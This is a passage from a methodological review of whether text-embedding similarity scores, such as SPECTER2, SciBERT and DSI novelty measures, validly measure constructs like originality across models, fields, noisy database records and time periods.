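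Compression also increases the relative effect of nuisance variables. If a length difference moves a cosine by 0.01, that is one seventh of SPECTER2's band but only a hundredth of a 0-to-1 scale. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) runs into a related problem when it converts free-text survey answers into points on a rating scale. The cosines between an answer and the statements describing each point typically differ by only 0.05 to 0.10. A standard conversion into probabilities turns cosines of 0.75 and 0.83 into 48% and 52%, which is almost no preference.

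Cosines can be compressed without changing the order of the pairs. The six encoders that Tacheny tested ranked sentence pairs about equally well, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.86 with human ratings. But a cut-off of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the pairs with all-mpnet-base-v2 and 84.5% with gte-base, while people rated 24.5% of the pairs that similar. Tacheny's correction fixed this on new pairs from the same benchmark, but the corrected values no longer matched human ratings on two datasets that people had rated under other instructions. A correction fitted to everyday sentences may therefore not hold for leases.

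### The case for specialist models and the case for general ones

The obvious remedy is a model trained on text from the field. Its training corpus includes many uses of the field's terms and of common words in their special senses. The corpus is often documented, so a researcher can check what it covers. Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues report that general embedding models often underperform in specialised fields, and that further training on chemistry improved their own encoder.

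The best evidence for general models comes from recent evaluations of chemistry search, in which modern general models frequently beat older specialist ones. Many of the older models are versions of BERT with extra training on chemistry papers but little or no training in comparing texts, whereas newer general models have had a great deal.

General models have another advantage when a study covers several fields. SciBERT's training corpus is 82% biomedical, so medicine is inside its domain and economics is mostly outside. If a study uses SciBERT to compare the two fields, any difference in their scores could come from this imbalance in the training data.

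The label "specialist" also leaves out the task a model was trained on. SPECTER2, for example, learned from citations, not from judgements of novelty. Replacing BERT with SciBERT did not improve DSI's prediction of citations, so training on text closer to the domain does not guarantee a better measure.

### What a benchmark average leaves open

SciRepEval is a standard benchmark of 24 tasks for models that embed scientific papers. In *SemCSE*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) report results on it for a range of models, including their own, also called SemCSE. Its classification tasks involve assigning papers to categories, its regression tasks involve predicting quantities such as citation counts, and its proximity tasks involve finding related papers. Higher scores are better.

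| Model | Kind | Classification | Regression | Proximity | Search | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciBERT | Scientific, masked language model | 63.9 | 27.3 | 66.3 | 68.2 | 57.4 |
| SPECTER2 (base version) | Scientific, trained on citations | 67.0 | 27.8 | 81.1 | 78.4 | 65.5 |
| SemCSE | Scientific, trained on summaries | 69.5 | 27.6 | 80.2 | 78.6 | 65.8 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | General, small | 64.0 | 20.1 | 80.7 | 79.6 | 63.1 |
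| NvEmbed-V2 | General, very large | 65.6 | 29.9 | 81.2 | 82.8 | 66.2 |

SciBERT and SPECTER2 are about the same size and both were trained on scientific papers, but SPECTER2 scores eight points higher. Training a model to compare papers therefore seems to matter more here than training it on scientific text. SPECTER2 and MiniLM, a general model with about a fifth as many parameters, differ by only 2.4 points.

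Most of SPECTER2's small lead over MiniLM comes from the regression tasks, such as predicting citation counts. The two models are nearly equal on proximity, and MiniLM is ahead on search. Most of SPECTER2's lead therefore matters little to a researcher who wants to measure how similar two papers are.

The benchmark's tasks also use the vectors differently than measurement does. In classification, a second program typically learns from labelled examples which directions in the vectors are useful. A cosine-based novelty score is computed without this training step, so it uses every direction, including those that reflect nuisance variables.

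Brinner and Zarrieß suspected that SciRepEval favours models trained on citations, because many of its proximity tasks use citations as the correct answer. They built a second benchmark that uses only distances between vectors. In one task, a model has to match each of 6,000 paper titles with its abstract. The correct abstract's average rank was 3.1 with MiniLM, 4.5 with SPECTER2 and 808 with SciBERT. In another, a model has to match the two halves of each abstract, and SPECTER2 (5.1) did better than MiniLM (8.2). MiniLM did better than SPECTER2 on average across all four tasks.

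SemCSE came first overall on this second benchmark, but its developers had trained it to place summaries, titles and sentences from the same paper close together, which is very similar to the benchmark's matching tasks. So on each benchmark, models seem to score better when their training resembles its tasks.

A third test gave a different result. In *Topic Is Not Agenda*, Yoo (2026) grouped 3.58 million papers by their citation links, first into sub-fields and then into narrower research agendas. Yoo then checked, for 1.6 million of these papers in eight fields, whether each one's ten nearest neighbours belonged to the same groups. SPECTER2 was the weakest of the four models, although learning from citations should have given it an advantage. Its neighbours shared the paper's sub-field 45% of the time and its research agenda 15% of the time, compared with 52% and 21% for Gemini, a general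 model from Google.

For one paper on ultraviolet observations of a class of young stars, all ten of its nearest neighbours were about the same stars, but only one belonged to the same agenda. The others used X-rays, infrared light or other methods. A novelty score based on nearest neighbours would therefore mostly measure how unusual a paper's topic is. The agendas come from an algorithm that groups citations, so the 15–21% isn't an exact error rate. However, the large drop from sub-field to agenda appears in every field and with every model.

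None of these benchmarks includes a construct like originality. They can rule out a model that fails badly at comparing papers, as SciBERT does when a researcher averages its token vectors or uses them directly. Finding out which of several decent models tracks a construct best requires ratings of that construct on the texts in question.

### How far a map of science depends on the model

A researcher without ratings can at least check whether the choice of model changes the findings. Treny Ortega (2026) did this in *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?*, encoding the titles and abstracts of 500,000 papers with each of ten models. The models include BERT, SciBERT, SPECTER2, MiniLM and two biomedical models. The papers come from OpenAlex, a free bibliographic catalogue, and cover 26 disciplines from 2000 to 2024.

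The models agreed closely on the broad layout of the disciplines. Treny Ortega averaged the vectors of each discipline's papers and compared how the models arranged the 26 averages. The similarity was 0.94, where 1 means identical, and fell to 0.63 when the papers were shuffled randomly between disciplines.

The models agreed much less about individual papers. Within a discipline and five-year period, two models shared on average about 8 of the 25 papers nearest to a given paper. In a search across 400,000 papers from all disciplines, they shared 17.5% of the nearest papers. The choice of input mattered about as much as the choice of model. On average, giving the same model only the title replaced 71% of the nearest papers, and switching models replaced 69%. The effect of title-only input varied widely by model, with 52% replaced for mpnet and 84% for SciBERT.

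The most important result for measurement is that models often disagree about which of two disciplines has the larger spread, meaning how far apart a discipline's papers lie. Researchers often interpret spread as diversity. Treny Ortega compared the spreads of all 325 possible pairs of disciplines, using 26 different selections of papers. In 80.6% of pairs, at least one model consistently found a larger spread in one discipline while another consistently found it in the other. All ten models agreed in only 12.9% of pairs.

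The 80.6% is easy to misread because ten models form 45 pairs, and stable disagreement in a single pair is enough to count. Many of the differences were also tiny. If a difference has to exceed 5% to count, the share with opposite answers falls to 29.5%, and at 10% to 5.8%. With no minimum difference, subtracting the average vector and rescaling reduced the share to 46.5%. But this correction also created new disagreements, and the reanalysis of the story experiment showed that it can reverse real effects.

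As a rough rule, a difference of a few per cent in spread shouldn't be trusted until a second model confirms it. Research using AI was found to cover a 4.63% smaller "diameter" in SPECTER2's space, which is a difference of about that size. That finding compares papers within a field instead of whole disciplines and uses a different measure, so Treny Ortega's percentages don't apply to it directly, but it would be easy to repeat the comparison with a second model.

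*Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) tested averaging over several models as a remedy for their disagreement, using language models that rate texts directly rather than embeddings. Seven models scored 1,946 company earnings calls on 13 measures such as sentiment and clarity, and their rankings correlated at only 0.52 on average. Averaging the seven models' scores gave a dependable ranking of the calls for 10 of the 13 measures, but dependable score levels for only five. Averaging embedding scores may well have the same limit.

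### Measurement invariance

Comparing novelty between disciplines or decades requires more than a score that works within each of them. Equal scores have to mean the same thing in every group, a property called measurement invariance. *Position* (2025), an argument against giving AI systems tests designed for people, quotes the standard definition by the statistician William Meredith. A score $X$ is invariant if, for every group $g$ and every level $y$ of the construct $\xi$,

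$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

Here $F$ is the distribution of the scores. Two equally novel papers should have the same score distribution, even if one is about ecology and the other about law.

Survey researchers test this in steps. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* explains the steps for a European survey of people's values. The lowest level, configural invariance, requires that the same questions measure the construct in every group. Metric invariance adds that a one-unit increase in the construct has the same effect on the answers in every group. Scalar invariance adds that the intercepts, the expected answers when the construct is at zero, are equal across groups.

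For a novelty score, the idea fits in one line. In group $g$,

$$\text{score} = a_g + b_g \times \text{novelty} + \text{error}$$

Suppose $b$ is 0.02 in both ecology and law, but $a$ is 0.10 in ecology and 0.06 in law. An ecology paper with a novelty of 1 scores 0.12, and a law paper needs a novelty of 3 to score the same. Metric invariance holds, so a researcher can still compare the novelty gap between large and small teams in ecology with the gap in law, but not the average novelty of the two fields. If $b$ also differed, for example because the encoder compresses the distances between legal texts, the comparison of teams would be invalid too.

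Standardising the scores within each field or year removes differences in $a$, but it also removes any real difference in average novelty. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* standardises within years. This corrects for differences in $b$ only if the true spread of novelty is the same in every group.

Yoo's results suggest that the same embedding similarity often means different things in different fields. With Gemini, a paper's ten nearest neighbours shared its research agenda 32% of the time in physics but only 12% in biomedicine, so a close neighbour is stronger evidence of a shared agenda in physics. Yoo suspects that web text contains more about physics and computer science than about drugs and proteins, which would make biomedicine less familiar to general models. But part of the gap arises because the physics groups are larger relative to the sample, which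 makes two random physics papers about five times as likely to share an agenda as two random biomedical ones.

The period a text comes from can cause similar errors. *Who Warmed the Archives?* (2026), which again tested direct ratings by language models, had six models estimate a warmth index for 702 historical texts with known values. Their errors grew steadily with the calendar year, by 0.34 points per century for Google's Gemini and 0.13 for Anthropic's Claude. A researcher without the true values would have seen a trend that was partly or wholly an artefact. Removing dates and other clues to the period from the texts hardly changed these rates.

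Researchers who use embeddings have tried several ways to limit drift:

- *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text* keeps the same anchor words and axes for every year, so the direction of measurement stays fixed. The study acknowledges that this isn't a full test of invariance, since people may start using the words differently.
- *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* retrains its word vectors for each year. This follows changes in vocabulary, but each year's scores then come from a different instrument.
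- *More of the same?* (2026), which finds that papers in eight fields increasingly resemble earlier ones, moves its cosine cut-off between 0.82 and 0.90 and checks whether a general crowding of the vectors could explain the rise. The rise persisted in most fields and at most cut-offs, and crowding didn't account for it.

The direct test is to collect ratings in every group and compare the fitted lines. The usual survey method compares several questions, so it doesn't apply to an embedding score, which is a single number per text. The ratings also have to be comparable, because if ecologists and lawyers use a five-point scale differently, the lines will differ even for a perfect score. Raters who know both fields, or a set of papers that both groups rate, would help to separate flaws in the score from differences in how the groups use the scale.

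### Testing for unfamiliar text

Collecting ratings is slow, so a cheaper check beforehand is useful. One check is how well the model predicts the text. The usual measure is perplexity, calculated from the probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_n$ that the model gives to the actual tokens:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\Bigr)$$

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/4, its perplexity on that text is 4. *Language Models* (2023), an introduction for general readers, explains that perplexity should be lower the more a text resembles the training data. For masked models such as BERT, researchers compute a "pseudo-perplexity" by hiding each token in turn and having the model predict it from the others.

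Low perplexity can also mean that a text is formulaic. *GePpeTto Carves Italian into a Language Model* (2020) tested an Italian model on kinds of text outside its training data. The model predicted laws better than news or forum comments, probably because legal writing follows fixed patterns. So leases might easily pass a perplexity check even if their vectors barely differ from one another.

Comparing models is also risky. *CardioLM* (2026), which presents language models for cardiology, warns that pseudo-perplexity may wrongly favour general models over specialist ones. A probable cause is that general models split specialist words into more pieces. If a general model splits "glutamate" into four pieces and only one is hidden, the other three make it easy to predict, while a specialist model with a single token for the word has to predict the whole word from context. Hiding all the pieces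 of a word at once would make the comparison fairer.

Perplexity also often describes the wrong model. Sentence encoders have been trained further to compare texts, and most no longer predict words, so researchers can only measure the perplexity of the model an encoder was built from. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark of how well models predict different kinds of text, recommends using perplexity to show what a model is learning, not what it should learn.

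Another check measures how far a new text lies from a set of known ones. *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers* (2021) uses the Mahalanobis distance. If the known texts have the average vector $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much they vary in each direction, the distance of a new vector $x$ is

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

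Suppose the known texts vary with a standard deviation of 2 along one direction and 0.2 along another. A new text 3 units from the mean in the first direction is 1.5 standard deviations away, while one 0.6 units from the mean in the second direction is 3 standard deviations away. The second text is more unusual, although it is closer to the mean in a straight line.

When the training data are secret, researchers can use the rated texts from the validation study as the known set. The test then checks whether new texts fall within the validated range, which is more useful to know than whether they resemble the training data. A large distance shows that the new texts differ from the rated ones, but length or formatting could cause it as easily as genre.

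A small distance from familiar texts is weaker evidence than it seems that a model represents a new text correctly, because the same model computes the distance. If the model treats "matrix" in a landscape ecology paper as a mathematical term, that error may place the paper close to familiar mathematics papers.

Keuren and colleagues altered the texts, which tests more directly whether the vectors respond to meaning and needs no raters. But the inserted words often make the sentences ungrammatical, and a single word has less effect in longer texts. Their Dutch model's overlap rose from 0.09 on short Dutch web sentences to 0.29 when they included longer ones. For mpnet, adding a single word sometimes nearly reversed the vector's direction, which is so unlike other results for mpnet that an error in the set-up seems likely.

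A researcher measuring novelty could adapt the method by making two versions of each abstract, one that rewords the main finding and one that replaces it with a different finding of the same length. Rewording should barely change the score, and the vector should move further when the finding is replaced than when it is reworded. If this difference is clear in abstracts that experts have rated but disappears in the new texts, the score probably does not work on the new texts, whatever their perplexity.

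## Noisy database text

An abstract can reach the encoder damaged even if its language, genre and field are familiar. Noise means characters and passages in a database record that the author did not write.

| Kind of noise | Example |
|---|---|
| Encoding debris | "& x158", probably the remains of the web code for the Czech letter Ř |
| Missing spaces | "ofCordycipitaceae" (a family of fungi) |
| Altered titles | "United-States" for "United States" |
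| Boilerplate | A publisher's copyright line |
| Scanning errors | "slove" for "slave" |

The first two examples come from the Web of Science abstracts that Culbert and colleagues scored. The third comes from an old forum post, *WoS/WoK and added hyphens in article titles*, whose author found that the publishers' files had the correct titles. The last comes from *A Data-driven Investigation of Euphemistic Language* (2025), a study of 19th-century American newspapers. It used word vectors to list likely misreadings, which human annotators then checked.

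Some passages are harder to classify. In "Gamszarea indonesiaca (Kurihara & Sukarno) Z.F. Zhang", the names after the species credit the scientists who named the fungus. Mycologists write these credits themselves, just as medical authors write labels such as "Methods:" because journals require them. Neither is strictly noise, but both can change a paper's score without making it more original. By contrast, a paper's authors don't write its KeyWords Plus, a set of index terms in Web of Science records. According to Clarivate's *Core Collection Full Record Details*, software generates them from the titles of the articles a paper cites, so a researcher who embeds them is partly scoring other people's titles.

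### How noise enters a score

Stray characters become tokens with vectors of their own. Missing spaces often do less harm than might be expected, because BERT's tokeniser splits text at punctuation as well as at spaces. It produces the same tokens for "cavernicola,Aspergillus" with or without a space after the comma. But "ofCordycipitaceae" has no punctuation, so the tokeniser treats the two words as one.

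This assumes that the punctuation is still there when the text is tokenised. The tokens that Culbert and colleagues print for the lichen title omit the hyphen in "Multi-aged" and the final full stop, which suggests that their code deletes punctuation before tokenising. If so, "cavernicola,Aspergillus" would become the single word "cavernicolaAspergillus", and the missing spaces would matter a great deal.

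Noise can also move sentence boundaries, which affects DSI because BERT reads one sentence at a time. Sentence-splitting software usually looks for a full stop followed by a space, so a missing space can merge two sentences, and initials like "Z.F." can cut one in half. A list without full stops counts as one long sentence. Culbert and colleagues cut sentences off at 512 tokens and report that some records reached the limit. Ordinary sentences are much shorter, so these were probably lists or merged text.

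Boilerplate raises some scores and lowers others. Suppose two abstracts have a cosine of 0.50, and the same copyright line is then added to both, making up 5% of each abstract's average vector. If the line's vector has a cosine of 0.2 with each abstract, and all vectors have length 1, the cosine between the abstracts rises to 0.51, so both papers look slightly less novel. This increase of about 0.01 is small, but larger than the 0.0081 shift that the Reddit study first reported as a loss of diversity.

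The same copyright line makes a paper look more original in a score that measures spread. If an abstract's ten sentences are 0.60 apart on average and the line is 0.70 from each of them, adding it raises the average to 0.618, an increase of about 0.8 standard deviations of BERT-DSI.

Section labels could have a similar effect. In the first study by Culbert and colleagues, the five subjects with the highest average DSI were all clinical, led by cardiology at 0.717. History had the lowest average, at 0.683. Clinical journals often require labelled abstracts, and history journals rarely do. Rescoring the abstracts without the labels would show whether the labels contribute to the gap.

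### Two abstracts about fungi

Culbert and colleagues illustrate DSI with the highest- and lowest-scoring abstracts in mycology, the subject with the widest range of BERT scores. The lichen paper scores lowest (0.563). Its abstract is clean prose that repeats phrases such as "forest fragments" and "surrounded by" in successive sentences, which keeps the spread low whether or not the findings are original.

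The text with the highest value (0.700) reports fungi from 13 limestone caves in China. It reads normally until the last passage, which lists 33 new species with spaces missing between the names.

The two abstracts' scores are 0.137 apart with BERT and 0.075 apart with SciBERT, but the smaller gap is not good evidence that SciBERT handles Latin names better. Culbert and colleagues chose the abstracts for their extreme BERT scores, so the scores would be closer together with almost any second model. In standard deviations, the gap is 6.2 with BERT and 4.6 with SciBERT. Because the two models' scores correlate at 0.70, a SciBERT gap of about 4.3 would be expected from this selection alone.

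Originality could explain the high score, because finding 33 new species is a real discovery, but BERT would produce much the same embeddings for a review that listed 33 long-known species. The Latin names could also explain the score, although the split-word experiments suggest that word fragments raise cosines, which would lower DSI.

The list itself may also raise the score, but it can't explain the whole score if the code follows the published formula, which compares sentences. The record has about 13 sentences, counting the title and the list, so the list is in 12 of the 78 pairs. If all the other pairs had the average distance for life sciences (0.614), the list would need an average distance of 1.17 from the other sentences to bring the score up to 0.700. That means a negative average cosine, which is very unlikely in a model whose vectors point in similar directions.

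The list of names would matter much more if the code compared individual words, as the original DSI does. For example, if names supplied 250 of the record's 550 tokens, about 70% of the token pairs would include a piece of a name. The list would also matter more if the code split it into several "sentences" at the initials.

A researcher could separate these explanations by editing the cave abstract and scoring each version:

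| Change to the abstract | What a clear fall in the score would suggest |
|---|---|
| Restore the spaces and delete stray codes | Bad formatting raised the score |
| Put each species in a sentence of its own | The length of the list "sentence" raised it |
| Replace the new names with well-known species | Unfamiliar names raised it |
| Replace the names with English names of trees | Latin raised it |
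| Delete the list | The list raised it, for whatever reason |

Deleting the list also shortens the text, so the researcher should compare the result with a version that loses an equally long passage of prose instead. The researcher should also run the test in reverse, by adding a list of common lichens to the lichen abstract. The list wouldn't make the paper more original, so a large increase in its score would show that lists alone can produce high scores.

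One pair of abstracts isn't enough to settle the matter, but other abstracts among the sample's 640 mycology papers probably end in similar lists. Culbert and colleagues considered cleaning such a large dataset out of scope. Cleaning a few hundred records is feasible, though, and scoring them is fast with the graphics-card version of their code, which takes about 0.19 seconds per abstract, compared with nearly four minutes for the ordinary version.

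### Experiments that add errors

Other researchers have damaged texts deliberately and measured how far the vectors move. *Prototype Transformer* (2026) includes 3,500 pairs of sentences that differ by one small change, and reports their average cosine under all-MiniLM-L6-v2:

| Change | Characters changed | Cosine with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 1.1 | 0.983 |
| Spelling variant ("color", "colour") | 1.2 | 0.956 |
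| Contraction ("cannot", "can't") | 2.5 | 0.895 |
| Abbreviation ("Doctor", "Dr.") | 7.2 | 0.894 |
| Synonym ("happy", "glad") | 5.9 | 0.828 |
| Typing error | 1.0 | 0.775 |

A typing error moves the vector further than replacing a word with a synonym. Changing "color" to "colour" hardly moves it, so the number of changed characters isn't what matters. This is probably because the model has learned "colour" but usually hasn't learned the misspelled word. The printed examples are very short ("He was happy."), so one error can damage a third of the text. It would have much less effect in a 250-word abstract.

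Reading text in smaller units helps a little with spelling errors. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compares two text-generating models on 110 prompts with and without a one-character error. The cosine between the clean and damaged versions was 0.857 for the model with ordinary tokens and 0.879 for the one that represents tokens by their bytes. In *CharacterBERT* (2020), the benefit was clearer when errors were common. On a medical language task, the letter-by-letter model beat BERT by less than 1 point (F1 out of 100) on clean text and by about 5 points when 40% of the test words were misspelled.

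Stray characters, such as those left by encoding errors, may do more harm than badly divided words and so deserve more attention. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) reports that the language model Qwen3-30B answered 93.5% of questions correctly when words were split at random points with their letters unchanged, compared with 94.1% normally. Inserting extra characters reduced accuracy sharply. However, the study tested question answering, which is a different task from producing a stable vector.

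Some of the measured change comes from how the vectors are compared. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) finds that character errors and typing errors alter GPT-2's internal vectors more than shuffling does. It also notes that errors change how the tokeniser splits the text, so vectors at matching positions may belong to different words.

Because baseline cosines differ between models, Heydari, Abbasi and colleagues (2026), in *CDAE*, also check how often a damaged sentence is still closest to its own original. With their encoder, which refines BERT's vectors, deleting half of a sentence's content words lowered its cosine with the original to 0.86, but the original was still the closest match 88% of the time. Deleting 90% lowered the cosine to 0.73 and the match rate to 47%. A researcher could run the same check on database records by testing whether each one is closest to the publisher's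 clean version of the same abstract.

*SAGE* (Goel, Lee and Ramchandran, 2025) tested five commercial embedding models on academic papers, legislation and news. It compared each document with a summary, a copy with superficial changes such as typing errors, and a copy with a changed meaning, for example through an added negation. A model passed if the superficially changed copy was closest to the original, the summary came next and the copy with a changed meaning came last. The models passed between 1.1% and 31.9% of the time, while a simple measure based on character edits passed 33.3% of the time.

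These figures are weaker evidence about the effect of noise than they appear to be. A long document with one added negation still shares nearly all its words with the original, while a summary shares far fewer, so a model can fail the test even if typing errors do not affect it.

The kind of error a researcher adds also matters. *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* (2026) trained the same model to correct scanned text using two kinds of artificial errors. When trained on random errors, the model made real scanned text 7.1% worse. When trained on confusions between letters that look alike, which scanners do make, it improved the text by 15.1%. A test of DSI should likewise add the errors found in Web of Science, such as missing spaces and broken character codes, as often as they occur there.

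### Random noise and systematic noise

*An Assessment of the Impact of OCR Noise on Language Models* (2022) notes that OCR noise can be systematic or not, and that scanned texts often seem good enough for tasks such as classification. Whether they are good enough for measurement depends on whether the noise is systematic.

Random noise is unrelated to anything the researcher studies, so it weakens correlations. If the variance it adds to the scores is a quarter of the variance from real differences between papers, a true correlation of 0.50 shrinks to about 0.45. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the shrinkage.

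Noise that varies by period or source can create a false correlation. Suppose a sample has equal numbers of papers from two periods, and scores and citations are unrelated within each period. If a formatting change raises scores by one standard deviation in one period, and citations happen to be one standard deviation higher in that period, the two correlate at 0.20 across the whole sample. A larger sample does not remove this correlation and makes it look more certain.

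A change in a database has been mistaken for a historical change. A study of research on artificial intelligence found an apparent turning point in 1991, when publications at least doubled. Weishu Liu (2021), in *Caveats for the use of Web of Science Core Collection*, traced most of the increase to missing abstracts in older records. In the database's science index, 0.5% of records from 1989 have an abstract, compared with 66.0% of those from 1991, so a search for "artificial intelligence" could find most older papers only by their titles.

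The same change could distort an embedding score. A researcher who embedded each record's title and abstract would compare mostly titles from 1989 with mostly full abstracts from 1992, and the difference in length alone could affect the score. Culbert and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling only abstracts with 199 to 299 spaces, but counting spaces undercounts the words in records with missing spaces.

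### The drop in the mid-1990s

In their first study, Culbert and colleagues found that DSI was higher and more variable before 1997, then fell and stayed roughly level. They attributed this pattern to their sample, which contained few older papers. The drop remained in the second study, whose sample was balanced by year, so uneven sampling didn't cause it.

Culbert and colleagues then suggested the database was responsible. Web of Science launched in 1997 and combined three older indexes, so the way records entered the database may have changed around then. They also considered a change in how scientists write, but it would be surprising if writers in nearly every field changed their style within the same two or three years.

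SciBERT-DSI didn't drop in four of the five fields, which is the main evidence against the database explanation. In the fifth, multidisciplinary sciences, SciBERT scores were higher from 1995 to 1998 and lower afterwards. Culbert and colleagues count this in favour of the database explanation, but the support is weak because the field has only 20 papers per year, so each yearly average has a standard error of about 0.004.

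A database change could lower only BERT's scores if BERT is more sensitive than SciBERT to whatever changed. One possible change is in the formatting of titles. HistCite, a program by Eugene Garfield, who founded the citation indexes, produced a list of 4,017 papers from 1960 to 2005. Its titles are in capitals, often with added hyphens ("IMAGE RETRIEVAL-SYSTEMS"), until late 1995, and nearly all are in ordinary type from early 1996. A second HistCite list has the same switch.

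Culbert and colleagues used versions of BERT and SciBERT that distinguish capitals from small letters, and they scored each title together with its abstract. BERT's vocabulary has no all-capitals entry for most words, so the tokeniser would break a title in capitals into many short pieces. In a record with a title and ten other sentences, the title is in 10 of the 55 sentence pairs. If capitals moved the title 0.1 further from every other sentence, DSI would rise by 0.018, or about 0.8 standard deviations.

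Nobody has tested this explanation, and its obvious weakness is that SciBERT should also break up words in capitals. Its scores should therefore have changed too, unless the pieces happen to be closer to ordinary sentences in SciBERT than in BERT.

A researcher could test whether the titles caused the drop by scoring all the papers again without them. If the drop remains, the cause is in the abstracts. Putting the titles from 1998 to 2000 into capitals would then show whether BERT's scores rise by the expected amount while SciBERT's stay the same. At 0.19 seconds per abstract, scoring the whole sample once takes less than three hours.

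The drop also affects the link between DSI and citations. Culbert and colleagues controlled for publication year as a linear trend, which can't fully account for a sudden drop. Giving each year its own term in the model would account for it, whatever the cause.

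## Evidence that embedding scores track the intended construct

Unfamiliar vocabulary, length, genre and damaged text can all weaken the link between a score and its construct, but the link may be weak even without these problems. Researchers can only find out how strong it is by comparing the scores with something outside the embeddings, and some comparisons are much harder to pass than others. A few studies make no comparison. Others check that obvious contrasts come out in the right order, or that texts singled out by experts score higher than the rest. The hardest test is agreement with human ratings of individual texts.

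### Novelty scores with no outside check

*Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* uses SPECTER2 to score the novelty of 13,847 articles, none of which were rated for novelty by people. After ChatGPT's release, scores for articles from countries where English isn't dominant fell by 0.176 standard deviations relative to those for articles from English-speaking countries. Because the study standardises scores within each year, this result describes only the gap between the two groups, not novelty in the field as a whole.

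The shift of 0.176 standard deviations is tiny in the original units. An article's average distance from its ten nearest predecessors was 0.060, with a standard deviation of 0.015, so the shift is less than 0.003 in cosine distance. If authors in one group began polishing their abstracts with a language model, the change in wording alone might produce it. The study acknowledges that SPECTER2 can't fully separate an idea from the language that expresses it.

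The score also depends heavily on the journal. The study's model explains 0.9% of the variation in scores without the journals and 17.2% with them. Some journals may publish newer ideas, but journals also specialise, so topic probably accounts for much of the difference between them.

The result barely changed when the study compared each article with 5, 15 or 20 neighbours instead of 10. That is evidence of reliability, but any error from SPECTER2 would affect all these versions. The study leaves comparison with expert judgement to future work.

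### Survey questions built to differ in one respect

Survey questions are close to ideal material for an embedding because they are short, plainly worded and similar to text that is common on the web. In *Evaluating the Construct Validity of Text Embeddings with Application to Survey Questions*, Fang, Nguyen and Oberski (2022) used templates to generate 5,436 questions of at most 25 words each. For example, a question about the state of health services had two otherwise identical versions, one about medical services and one about religious services. If the vectors track what a question is about, the health question should be closer to the medical one than to the religious one.

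Two sentence encoders built on BERT-like models put the similar question closer in 98.3% and 96.8% of cases, and Google's Universal Sentence Encoder did so in 95.4%. Plain BERT, GloVe and fastText didn't do so consistently.

Fang and colleagues also tested whether scores depend more on meaning than on form, by checking whether a question was closer to a reworded version of itself than to a question on a different subject in the same format. The three sentence encoders passed in 98.8%, 97.9% and 87.2% of cases, and BERT again failed. But a simple method that counts words and gives rare ones more weight passed in 94.5%. Reworded questions still share the words that name their subject, so a method can pass most of this test by matching words.

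These tests only require the right order within pairs that the researchers designed, and guessing would succeed half the time. They don't show that a cosine of 0.7 means more similarity than 0.6 between arbitrary questions.

Fang and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to recover properties of the questions from their vectors. BERT's vectors contained more information about a question's length and grammatical format than the sentence encoders' vectors. They count this in BERT's favour, because a full representation of a survey question should include its form. For a distance score, though, length and format are usually nuisance variables, and distances between BERT vectors may partly reflect them.

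No model did better than random word vectors at recovering the broad type of question, such as whether it asks about feelings or about norms. For measuring question type, the embeddings would therefore add nothing beyond which words the question contains.

In the study's last test, Fang and colleagues predicted how 2,204 people in the United Kingdom answered 94 questions in the European Social Survey. They hid a tenth of the questions at a time and predicted each person's answers to them from the person's background and vectors representing the questions' wording. Guessing each person's average answer gave a correlation of 0.187 with the real answers. A random forest, which is a flexible prediction method, beat this with every embedding, and it did better with embeddings than with word counts. A linear method did no better than guessing the average answer.

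This is evidence that the vectors contain information relevant to how questions behave. But the random forest learned which parts of the vectors to use from thousands of known answers, while a cosine score is computed without that training. The gains were also much smaller when Fang and colleagues measured the size of the errors instead of the correlation, so the predictions captured who would answer higher or lower more accurately than they captured the answers themselves.

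### Papers that experts have tagged as novel

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers*, test novelty scores on the journal *PLoS ONE*. They measure distances between MeSH terms, the subject headings that the US National Library of Medicine assigns to biomedical papers. They combine three distances, based on how the terms co-occur in 24 million papers, text embeddings of the terms' names from OpenAI's ChatGPT-3.5, and the terms' positions in the MeSH hierarchy. A paper's novelty is the share of its term pairs that fall among the most distant 10%.

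The criterion comes from H1 Connect, a website where experts recommend biomedical papers and tag their reasons. Zhao and colleagues took 874 papers with a tag that suggests novelty. They matched each one with a paper that had no such tag but the same year, issue, discipline and number of authors, and repeated the matching five times.

The analysis counts each tagged paper five times, once for each matching, which makes the standard errors too small. The last column shows standard errors estimated with each tagged paper counted once.

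| Tag | Tagged papers | Average score, tagged | Average score, matched | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any novelty tag | 874 | 0.138 | 0.135 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Interesting hypothesis | 188 | 0.157 | 0.135 | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| New finding | 764 | 0.141 | 0.135 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| New drug target | 84 | 0.156 | 0.141 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| Technical advance | 206 | 0.135 | 0.131 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

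Zhao and colleagues report significant differences for hypotheses, findings and drug targets. With the larger standard errors, only the difference for hypotheses is clearly more than chance. That difference is about 0.22 standard deviations, or a correlation of roughly 0.11 between the tag and the score.

The text embeddings contributed little even to this. The weighting method gave them 7% of the combined distance, and the embedding distance on its own didn't match any tag significantly. The names are hard to embed because they are only a few words long and full of specialist vocabulary.

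The criterion is also weak. Experts probably never assessed most of the matched papers, so some must be just as novel as the tagged ones. H1 Connect defines a "new finding" as original data, models or hypotheses, which describes most research papers. Even a perfect novelty score would show only a small difference between the two groups, so the study is poor evidence for or against embedding distance.

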